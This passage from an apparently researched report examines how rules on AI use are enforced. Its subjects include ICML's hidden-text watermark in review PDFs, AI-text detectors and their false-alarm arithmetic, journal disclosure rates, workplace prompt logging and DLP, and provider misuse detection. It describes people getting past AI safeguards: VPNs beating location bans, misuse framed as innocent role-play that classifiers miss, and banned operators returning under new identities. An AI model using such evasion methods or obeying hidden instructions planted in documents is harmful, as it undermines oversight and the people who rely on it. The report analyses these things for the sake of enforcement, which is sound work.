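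The watermark exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for this reason. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2 per cent of all submissions, which also penalised their co-authors. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper to reject. ICML deleted every flagged review and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the watermark phrases.

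### How much the watermark missed

The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1 per cent of all reviews. That total includes some 34,000 reviews by reviewers under the permissive policy, who had not promised to avoid LLMs. The 795 make up 1.5 per cent of the 53,000 reviews under the ban.

Even this is a lower bound. The watermark fails if the LLM ignores the instruction, or if the reviewer removes it or rewrites the answer. It also fails if a reviewer only asks a chatbot to explain the paper, which the ban also forbade. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so a careful violator could have avoided it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may have caught only some of the "most egregious and careless uses".

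Dividing the detected cases by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total, but nobody knows the true detection rate. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. If the watermark caught 80 per cent of the reviews that broke the ban, there were 795 / 0.8, or about 990, which is 1.9 per cent of the reviews under the ban. This assumes that every violator uploaded the PDF and pasted in the answer unchanged. If only one violating review in ten was produced that way, the detection rate would be 8 per cent and the total about 9,900, or 19 per cent.

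An anonymous survey after the review process suggests that the watermark missed most violators. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 22.5 per cent admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded the reviewers whom the watermark had caught, who numbered 506 out of about 11,000, or 4.6 per cent. If the respondents were typical of the rest, about 26 per cent of reviewers under the ban used an LLM, including those caught, and the watermark detected fewer than one in five of these users.

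The respondents may not have been typical, since fewer than a tenth of those eligible replied and winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Kim and colleagues corrected for the excess of award winners and got almost the same result, 23.3 per cent. As the student surveys showed, some people also hide AI use in anonymous questionnaires.

The ban did change behaviour, however. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,900 reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two, then ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram classified 48.2 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4 per cent under the permissive policy. Because the assignment was random, the gap of 13 percentage points is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use. Pangram makes errors and the ban exempted grammar checkers, so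 the other 51.8 per cent of reviews under the ban is not a violation rate. Among reviewers who avoided LLMs and explained why, 61.7 per cent mentioned complying with the policy.

The permissive policy made finer distinctions between allowed and forbidden uses, and 36.5 per cent of surveyed reviewers under it admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade, such as asking an LLM to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. The organisers had conceded in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of this policy, including its requirement to use only LLMs that protect privacy.

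### Why a text detector is a weaker test

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used Pangram to enforce a limit on AI use in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for peripheral changes to the main text. Pangram divides a paper into stretches and flags those it considers likely to contain AI-generated writing. It flagged every stretch in 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2 per cent). NeurIPS warned that such a score shows substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that AI wrote all of it. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 papers and request evidence of how another 123 were written.

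A detector score measures whether a text looks AI-generated, while most rules govern how the writer used AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) show in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that a detector can therefore flag permitted use and miss violations. Most conferences' rules allow a reviewer to form an opinion, write it down and have a chatbot correct the English, but a detector may flag the resulting review. A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot and then writes every word of the review alone passes the detector despite breaking the rules.

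Rare violations make the problem worse. Let *v* be the share of people who break the rule, *t* the share of violators whom the detector flags, and *f* the share of compliant people whom it flags. Most of the people it flags will be innocent whenever

(1 − *v*) × *f* > *v* × *t*.

If 20 of 1,000 reviewers break a rule, a detector that flags 80 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 16 violators and 49 compliant reviewers.

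This difficulty remains even if a detector almost never mistakes human writing for AI. If a rule permits polishing with AI, *f* includes everyone whose permitted polishing sets off the detector. The error rate a detector company measures on purely human text can therefore be far lower than the rate at which its detector flags people who followed the rules.

### What journals' disclosure rules achieved

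Most journals let authors use AI but require them to disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 per cent of the journals had a policy. AI use grew rapidly from 2023, and He and Bu found no significant difference in growth between journals with a policy and those without.

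This finding is weak evidence of whether authors broke the rules, because nearly all the rules allowed AI. Only 27 of the journals banned it, while 3,556 required disclosure. He and Bu also did not know when each journal introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

Counting disclosures tests the rules more directly. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1 per cent. By early 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43 per cent, but they estimated that about 40 papers in that period used AI for each one that disclosed it. This statistical estimate covers the papers as a group, so it can't identify which ones used AI without disclosing it. The search also covered only methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals want the statement elsewhere, such as in a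 cover letter or just before the references.

Publishers can count the AI-use declarations authors make when submitting manuscripts. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports these counts for 13 journals of the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers 49 journals of the BMJ Group, another medical publisher. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also ran its manuscripts' abstracts through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

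| Publisher | Submissions | Period | Disclosed AI use | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network | 82,829 | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7%, rising from 1.6% to 4.2% | None for the same manuscripts |
| BMJ Group | 25,114 | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | 50% to 76% of researchers report using AI in general surveys |
| AACR | 7,177 | January to June 2025 | 9% | Pangram flagged 36% of abstracts |

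The BMJ comparison is loose, because a researcher who uses AI for some work may not have used it on the manuscript. The AACR figures are more informative because both describe the same manuscripts. Even if Pangram flagged the abstract of every manuscript with disclosed AI use, 27 per cent of all manuscripts, or three quarters of those flagged, had a flagged abstract and no disclosure.

### Whether a missing disclosure is a lie

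Detector error explains very little of the AACR gap. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested the AACR's detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged 40 (0.22 per cent). Error may matter more elsewhere. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a report that 90 per cent of papers contained AI-generated text while 1 per cent disclosed it, and argues that oversensitive detectors and inconsistent guidelines may have contributed to that gap.

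Detectors can also make the gap look too small. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2 per cent of articles in *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, and that it caught only 40 per cent of the papers that mentioned using an LLM. If it missed undisclosed use equally often, and false alarms were negligible, the true share would be 11.2 / 0.4, or 28 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because the disclosed use may have been too light to detect.

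Exemptions are a more serious objection to calling the authors who disclosed nothing dishonest. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish AI-written text from text that AI had translated or edited, and some policies don't require authors to disclose editing. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that NeurIPS did not ask authors to disclose routine language editing in 2026, whereas ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, required it. Leaving the same editing undisclosed would therefore break only ICLR's rule.

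Disclosure rates also depend on how publishers ask. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 3.7 per cent of engineering articles from 2025, mostly from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. Disclosure was far more common in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found it in 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR, which required a statement, and 40 per cent of papers at EMNLP, a language-technology conference that used a checklist. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained an identical statement that the LLM had only improved the language. A copied statement meets the requirement but may not describe what the author did.

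Asking every author does not guarantee disclosure, however. The JAMA journals require authors to answer questions about AI use, yet only 2.7 per cent declared any. They could not have overlooked the rule, so anyone who used AI to write or edit a manuscript and answered "no" either misunderstood the question or made a false statement.

Authors have some reason to fear disclosing AI use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The penalty may depend on who is judging and how much the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems acting as reviewers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised authors for disclosing that AI had done all the work.

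Authors who hide AI use out of fear are not innocent, because they know they are hiding it. He and Bu describe such authors as taking a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that description in an interview with Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, saying "I would describe it as a lie."

Glynn's description fits authors who knew that the rule covered what they had done, but detection data cannot show how many knew this. Admissions give a rough idea of how many knowingly stay silent. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17 per cent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Some of them may have published in journals that had no disclosure rule.

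### Crowd workers

Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys face a similar problem, since they learn nothing about a person from a chatbot's answer. In 2023, a research team estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used LLMs when asked to summarise a text. Blocking copy and paste reduced the estimated use but did not end it.

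In a newer test, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They told participants that their typing would be recorded. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question.

Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7 per cent of participants in the standard survey on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, which Newton used for the British cheating study, they flagged 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody. This result is encouraging, but the groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference, and finding no cases among 50 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Xu and Malkin did not try the request on Mechanical Turk,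 so their study cannot show whether it would work where AI use is common.

Xu and Malkin also asked everyone at the end whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. All the Prolific participants said no, including the few whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. If those few did use AI, they broke no promise, because they had not been told to avoid it, but their denials were false.

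Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk produced mixed results. At least 27.5 per cent of participants still appeared to use an LLM, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. There was no keystroke record for 13.7 per cent, which suggests they had disabled the software that enforced the block.

Many researchers may not notice when crowd workers submit LLM-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen LLM-generated ones. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them.

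### Why ICML could enforce its pledge

ICML reviewers under the stricter policy had promised not to use an LLM at all, so the organisers only had to prove that a reviewer had used one to show a violation. The same watermark, which relied on phrases hidden in the paper's PDF, also flagged about 2.9 per cent of reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on those. A reviewer under that policy could have given an LLM the PDF, asked it to polish a draft, and ended up with the hidden phrases in the review without breaking the rules.

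The low risk of false accusations made a severe penalty defensible. If ICML had used a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of compliant reviews, it would have falsely accused reviewers over about 530 reviews, compared with the 795 it actually flagged. Journals that detect AI-generated text do not have comparable proof that an author broke a disclosure rule.

The effect of the penalty on behaviour is harder to establish. When the AACR banned its reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, the number of flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50 per cent, but the two counts give a drop of 26 per cent. They mention no penalty, which may be why the effect faded. But the Prolific participants who were asked to avoid AI appeared to comply without a stated penalty, and the threat of losing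 a paper did not stop hundreds of ICML reviewers. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty that large should deter even when the probability of detection is modest, so many of those reviewers probably did not expect anyone to check.

Future reviewers will expect a check and will know how to avoid the watermark, which some respondents to ICML's survey called "already obsolete". Others suggested that conferences provide an approved LLM that logs its own use, but Kim and colleagues point out that this would not stop reviewers from using a different one.

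## Logging and monitoring AI use in the workplace

An employer can check much more than a conference can, because it usually owns the computer, runs the network and pays for the AI account. Suppose a bank employee pastes a customer's complaint, including the customer's name and card number, into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply. If the employee uses a work laptop and a work account, up to six systems can record part of this, from the sign-in to the full text of the prompt.

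| Where | What it can record | What it misses | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Programs, files, copied and pasted text | Any device without the monitoring software | Employer |
| Browser | The site, the text entered and the files uploaded | Other browsers and profiles, and apps the rules don't name | Employer, often in a software supplier's cloud |
| Company network | The site's domain and the time; the full text if the company decrypts traffic | Home connections and mobile data | Employer or its security supplier |
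| Identity system | Which work account signed in to which tool, and when | Personal accounts, and everything after sign-in | Employer or its sign-in supplier |
| Approved gateway | The person or application, the model and the amount of use; the full text if the employer keeps it | Any tool that staff reach another way | Employer |
| Provider's enterprise log | The account, time and action; in some products, chats and files | Personal accounts, and use that the contract or settings exclude | AI provider, which gives the employer access |

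Of the six methods, only monitoring software on the laptop can detect a model running locally, because prompts to that model never leave the laptop.

Controls in the browser can inspect the prompt, but they cover fewer tools. Microsoft builds them into Edge for Business, the work version of its browser. They check the text an employee enters into a chatbot, allow or block it, and record the decision. On employer-managed laptops, they can also stop staff from opening the same chatbot in an unprotected browser. But the rules apply only to apps the employer selects, and Microsoft supports 21 consumer apps. Claude is not among them, although Netskope (2026), which sells software for inspecting cloud traffic, found Claude in use at 79 per cent of the European organisations in its data.

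Web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary network log contains a domain such as chatgpt.com but not the prompt. Victoria's child protection department had this kind of log. To read the prompt, a company has to decrypt the traffic, typically by installing its own certificate on staff laptops so that a security server can inspect each connection. Domains also reveal little about AI features inside other products. In Netskope's European data, 64 per cent of people used AI applications directly, but 95 per cent used software with AI features built in, such as meeting transcription.

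A gateway is a company-run server that approved AI requests pass through on their way to the provider. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers. Staff and applications hold only an internal credential, and the gateway adds the AI provider's key, so it can tie each request to a person or a registered application. If the access check or the check for sensitive data fails to run, the gateway does not forward the request. The metrics service derives its figures from the text passing through without storing it. If that service fails, requests still go through, so the metrics can have gaps.

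AI providers also keep logs that business customers can consult. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an activity feed that lists who did what and when. The feed goes back up to six years but contains no prompt text. Enterprise customers can retrieve chats and files separately. If the bank employee deletes the chat, the employer can confirm that it existed but can't recover its text. Some customers can switch the recording off. The feed records who did so, but nobody can later reconstruct what happened while it was off. Anthropic offers no message text for software that calls Claude with an API key or for sessions under *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs.

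Other providers make different records available. OpenAI gives ChatGPT Enterprise customers time-stamped conversations and uploaded files. But it keeps its compliance logs for only 30 days, so an employer that wants a longer record has to download them regularly. Microsoft records which files its Copilot assistant opened to answer a prompt, but identifies the prompt only by a number. Microsoft also has a separate tool that tries to retrieve conversations with agents that customers build in Copilot Studio.

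These differences matter in an investigation because only a record of the full text would have shown whether the Victorian child protection worker entered names.

### How software decides that a prompt is sensitive

Netskope reports that its typical customer sends 18,000 prompts a month to AI applications. Few employers could read every prompt, so *data loss prevention* (DLP) software scans them first.

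The simplest rules look for patterns. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes rules that combine a main pattern with supporting evidence nearby. A rule for US social security numbers might count nine digits as a match only if a name, a date of birth or an account number appears within 250 characters. Some rules also use a checksum. For payment cards, a fixed formula determines the last digit from the others, so a random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing the test.

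The employer then chooses how much evidence to require. Microsoft's high-confidence setting produces the fewest false alarms but misses sensitive text most often, while the low-confidence setting does the reverse.

A pattern would catch the card number in the bank complaint but miss most of the sensitive information in the Victorian court report, which described a family in ordinary prose. For such text, DLP software uses models that pick out names, addresses or medical terms. An employer can also give the software a database of customer records to check for exact matches. *SafeGPT* (2026) proposes a system for companies that adds a model fine-tuned on company data, which uses context to recognise things like internal project names. The system then compares the prompt's meaning with the company's documents to catch secrets that the employee has paraphrased.

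When a prompt matches a rule, the software can record it and let it through, warn the employee, or block the prompt. PayPal's gateway can also delete the sensitive part or replace it with a reversible placeholder. For example, the provider would receive a complaint from "Customer A" instead of the customer's name.

### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, most of the prompts that DLP software flags can be false alarms, as with detectors of AI-written text. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's 18,000 monthly prompts, or 180, contain data that staff may not share. If the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag 162 prompts correctly and about 356 wrongly.

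- Real violations flagged: 180 × 0.90 = 162
- Harmless prompts flagged: 17,820 × 0.02 ≈ 356
- Share of alarms that are real: 162 / (162 + 356) ≈ 31 per cent

More than two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the software correctly passes 98 per cent of harmless prompts. Checking all 518 alarms at five minutes each would take a reviewer about 43 hours a month. For correct alarms to outnumber false ones, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01 × 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.9 per cent.

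A stricter rule that wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of harmless prompts but catches 70 per cent of violations would raise 126 real alarms and about 36 false ones. This raises the share of real alarms to 78 per cent, but the software would miss 54 violations instead of 18.

The right balance depends on what happens after a match. A false alarm that is only logged takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a false block interrupts someone's work and may lead them to use their phone next time. Too many alarms can also weaken deterrence, because flagging a violation doesn't make detection more likely if nobody reads the alert.

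The average Netskope customer detects 223 AI-related data violations a month. That count can include false alarms, and it omits leaks that no rule matched. Over the year, incidents doubled while prompts increased sixfold, so detections per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope thinks many leaks go unnoticed, since half of the organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI applications. That is plausible, but detections per prompt would also fall if the newer prompts were more often harmless.

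### Use that falls outside the record

The largest gap in all these records is use on personal accounts and personal devices. In data from October 2024 to October 2025, Netskope found that 47 per cent of people who used generative AI used personal accounts and 62 per cent used accounts that their organisation managed. These figures include 9 per cent who used both, so about 38 per cent used only personal accounts, and the provider's enterprise log would not record their use.

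The figures come from Netskope's customers, and the company sells the controls it recommends. Organisations that buy traffic inspection probably differ from those that don't. The telemetry has one clear advantage over the surveys because it doesn't depend on people admitting what they do.

The 47 per cent figure covers only traffic that Netskope's software can inspect. It includes an employee who signs in to a personal ChatGPT account on a work laptop. If the same employee photographs the screen and uploads the picture from a phone on mobile data, no employer system records the upload, so the figure leaves it out.

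Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, gives a higher figure, with 67 per cent of users reaching AI services through non-corporate accounts on corporate devices, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Verizon also sells security services. Its data come from different organisations, so the two percentages do not estimate the same quantity.

In Verizon's report, the 45 per cent figure for regular AI use on corporate devices includes approved tools, but the company's press release describes it as the use of unapproved AI.

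### What the law allows and how staff react

A full-text log of what staff tell a chatbot is the most complete record of AI use but also the most intrusive, since it may include questions about their health or their manager. It also creates another copy of the client data that the rule is meant to protect.

In the European Union, prompts that an employer can link to an employee are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer needs a legal ground for monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a valid ground, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Many employers rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the interests of staff. Systematic monitoring will often require a written impact assessment beforehand. US federal law gives employers more freedom to monitor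 their own systems, although New York requires employers to give new staff written notice.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer dismissed for using a work messaging account privately. The company had recorded the engineer's messages, including some to close family. The national courts had not properly examined whether the company gave notice that it might read the messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. By that reasoning, a list of the domains staff visit, or a rule that stores only flagged prompts, could be easier to justify as proportionate than a permanent archive of everything staff type.

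Some countries also require employers to involve staff representatives. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a works council asked Hamburg's labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court refused, partly because the company had no access to the data in those accounts. This gives employers an incentive to leave staff on private accounts, which may not require the works council's agreement, instead of moving them to accounts the employer can audit, which probably would.

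The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, delayed them. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers employment, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

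A general chatbot that helps a bank employee write letters would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act does not require the bank to log the employee's prompts. But an AI tool that evaluates employees' behaviour from their prompts could count as high-risk, and would then need its own log.

Legal monitoring can still have unwanted effects. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more stressed, and they performed no better. They also broke workplace norms slightly more often, but this may be because employers monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

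*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. This research concerns monitoring in general, and logging AI prompts may affect people differently. Still, it suggests that employers should explain what they record and why before monitoring starts, as European law requires.

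### Whether bans hide use and approved tools bring it back

Opponents of bans argue that staff will keep using AI in secret, and that an approved tool with a log would let employers see that use. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, cites Verizon's figures in support of governed access over a ban. But those figures measure how common AI use is, so they can't show what happens after an employer bans it.

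The best evidence on bans comes from outside the workplace. When the ICML conference randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on AI, the ban reduced AI use, but many reviewers under it reported in an anonymous survey that they had used AI anyway. A ban can therefore reduce AI use but also lead some people to hide it. Employers may get different results, since they can discipline staff but also put them under more pressure to work fast.

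Netskope says blocking unwanted AI applications is very effective. The number of applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose from six to eight. This small increase may not be evidence that blocking works, because staff may never have wanted to use most of the new applications, and the count of applications in use excludes phones.

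The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent in a year, while the share on managed accounts rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The number of people using personal accounts probably still rose, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. An organisation with 100 AI users at the start would have had 78 on personal accounts. A year later, it would have had 300 users, with 141 on personal accounts.

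Netskope's European figures, which run to March 2026, give a similar picture.

| Per 100 people in the European data | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI applications | 35 | 65 |
| Used personal accounts (79%, then 43% of AI users) | 28 | 28 |
| Used managed accounts (28%, then 72% of AI users) | 10 | 47 |

Managed accounts spread quickly, but the number of people using personal accounts did not fall. Some people may have switched to managed accounts while new users started on personal ones, and the number might have grown without managed accounts. The calculation is also rough. In Netskope's global report, only 15 per cent of people use AI monthly, so the two reports may define users differently.

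Supplying an approved AI tool may not be enough to stop staff from using others. In Europe, the share of AI users with both personal and employer-managed accounts rose from 7 to 15 per cent, which Netskope attributes partly to managed tools being less convenient or lacking features. In a survey of health workers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools to hospitals, half of those who had used unapproved AI did so to work faster, EMARKETER reports. About a third said that they had no approved tool or that it lacked the functions they needed. Buying a tool helps staff who have none, but they will still be tempted by an unapproved tool that is faster.

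Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* reports that prompts outside the approved tool fell by 92.8 per cent within 30 days of a customer blocking unapproved tools and directing staff to Microsoft Copilot. Aona sells the browser extension that recorded the prompts, does not name the customer, and describes no comparison group. The customer introduced the block and the redirection together, so their effects cannot be separated. The extension would have recorded the same fall if staff had moved all of the missing prompts to private phones.

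No independent study appears to have measured employees' AI use across all their devices before and after their employer banned AI tools or supplied a logged alternative. An employer with many offices could test the effect of a logged tool by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the offices first. It would need to run a list experiment in every office before and after that rollout, because its logs would not show whether staff had stopped using unapproved tools or moved to using them on their phones. A list experiment is a survey that estimates how common a behavior is without identifying who does it.

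## How AI providers check what customers said they would do

When an employee uses a personal chatbot account, the chatbot's provider has a record of that use that the employer lacks. The provider also has its own rules, which customers accept when they sign up. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid, among other things, malicious hacking, scams, election interference, academic dishonesty and using its models to train a competing model. Accepting such a policy is a self-attestation. The policy becomes a control only when the provider examines what customers do and can end their access.

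OpenAI once tried to check purposes in advance by having developers register their applications. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It has since brought back advance checks for a few groups. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, customers need OpenAI's approval to use its models for national security or law enforcement, or to run a service that gives other people direct access to the models.

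### From sign-up to suspension

The first checks come when a customer opens an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so each can turn away customers whose network address or payment details show they are in the excluded country. Customers can evade these checks fairly easily. Russian operators who used ChatGPT for an influence campaign in Latin America hid their location with VPNs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

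Anthropic can also demand proof of identity later, if it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But a customer who could pass an identity check can still have their access stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole an API key, the credential that lets software call a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

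Once a customer starts sending prompts, classifiers score the prompts and the model's answers for forbidden content. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve covert access to AI models.

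Misuse is much harder for a classifier to detect when the text looks innocent. A China-based studio used Claude to play human users on more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it.

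In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins, mostly with the stated aim of finding new medicines, but the same methods could produce poisons. Anthropic's classifier allowed most of this work by design, because the company believes intent cannot be reliably identified in such technical fields. Anthropic still banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

Banning users for their location was much easier than banning them for their purpose, just as ICML found it easier to prove that a reviewer had used AI than to prove what they had used it for. But location bans also remove harmless users. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

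Investigators find other misuse only by comparing accounts. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. They have also used Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises large numbers of conversations, to find patterns that classifiers miss in single exchanges.

The usual penalty is a ban. Its severity, *F* in the deterrence condition *p* × *F* > *g*, depends heavily on the customer. A bank whose staff rely on a model would lose a great deal, while an anonymous reseller would only have to buy another account. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, but the operator was back within days and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

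Providers try to raise this cost by banning whole networks of linked accounts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI has banned thousands of coordinated accounts in some weeks of 2026 and tens of thousands in others. Bans on that scale can catch innocent users. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected complaints from people who said they had lost accounts they had neither shared nor resold, though people who had done so would probably make the same claim. In a better-supported case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

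### Wider access for a declared purpose

Classifiers that stop attackers also obstruct network defenders, since both groups need to find weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some safeguards for approved security workers.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out three levels of access for its GPT-5.5 models. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Approved users get fewer refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware, and a smaller group can use a specialised model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Cycode, a software security company in the programme, says some blocks still apply to verified users, including those on ransomware and mass data theft.

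| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What applicants must prove | For individuals, their identity, with a government ID | Identity of the applicant and organisation |
| What they state | Their security capabilities and the defensive work they plan | Their security work, and that they have the required security controls |
| Limits after approval | Internal use on systems they own or may test; no resale; usage policies still apply | Safeguards relaxed only for the approved tier; usage policy still applies |

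The identity checks use documents, but the declared purpose is taken largely on the applicant's word. Organisations that join OpenAI's programme also give OpenAI formal warranties. If a warranty is false, OpenAI may have a legal remedy, but the warranty does not help it detect the falsehood.

A user's claim to have permission to test a particular system is the hardest to check, because the prompts look the same whether or not the claim is true. A provider could give the user a code to place on the server, which is how website owners often prove that they control a domain. Neither company's published requirements appear to include such a test.

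Identity checks still help because they make a ban harder to escape. A banned user can buy another email address for almost nothing but can't easily get another government ID. OpenAI has also required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This should make approved accounts harder to steal or share.

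OpenAI wants approved organisations to keep a separate workspace for internal security work, with no traffic from their own customers. This makes the declared purpose somewhat easier to check, since unrelated requests should stand out. OpenAI's Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, says the measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has refused or how many approved users it has caught breaking the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether these programmes keep out attackers or mainly inconvenience defenders. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of passing the identity check and still being refused, without a reason or a way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved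 the same person instantly.

### Copying campaigns that passed at sign-up

The clearest evidence that a customer's usage can expose a false declaration comes from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

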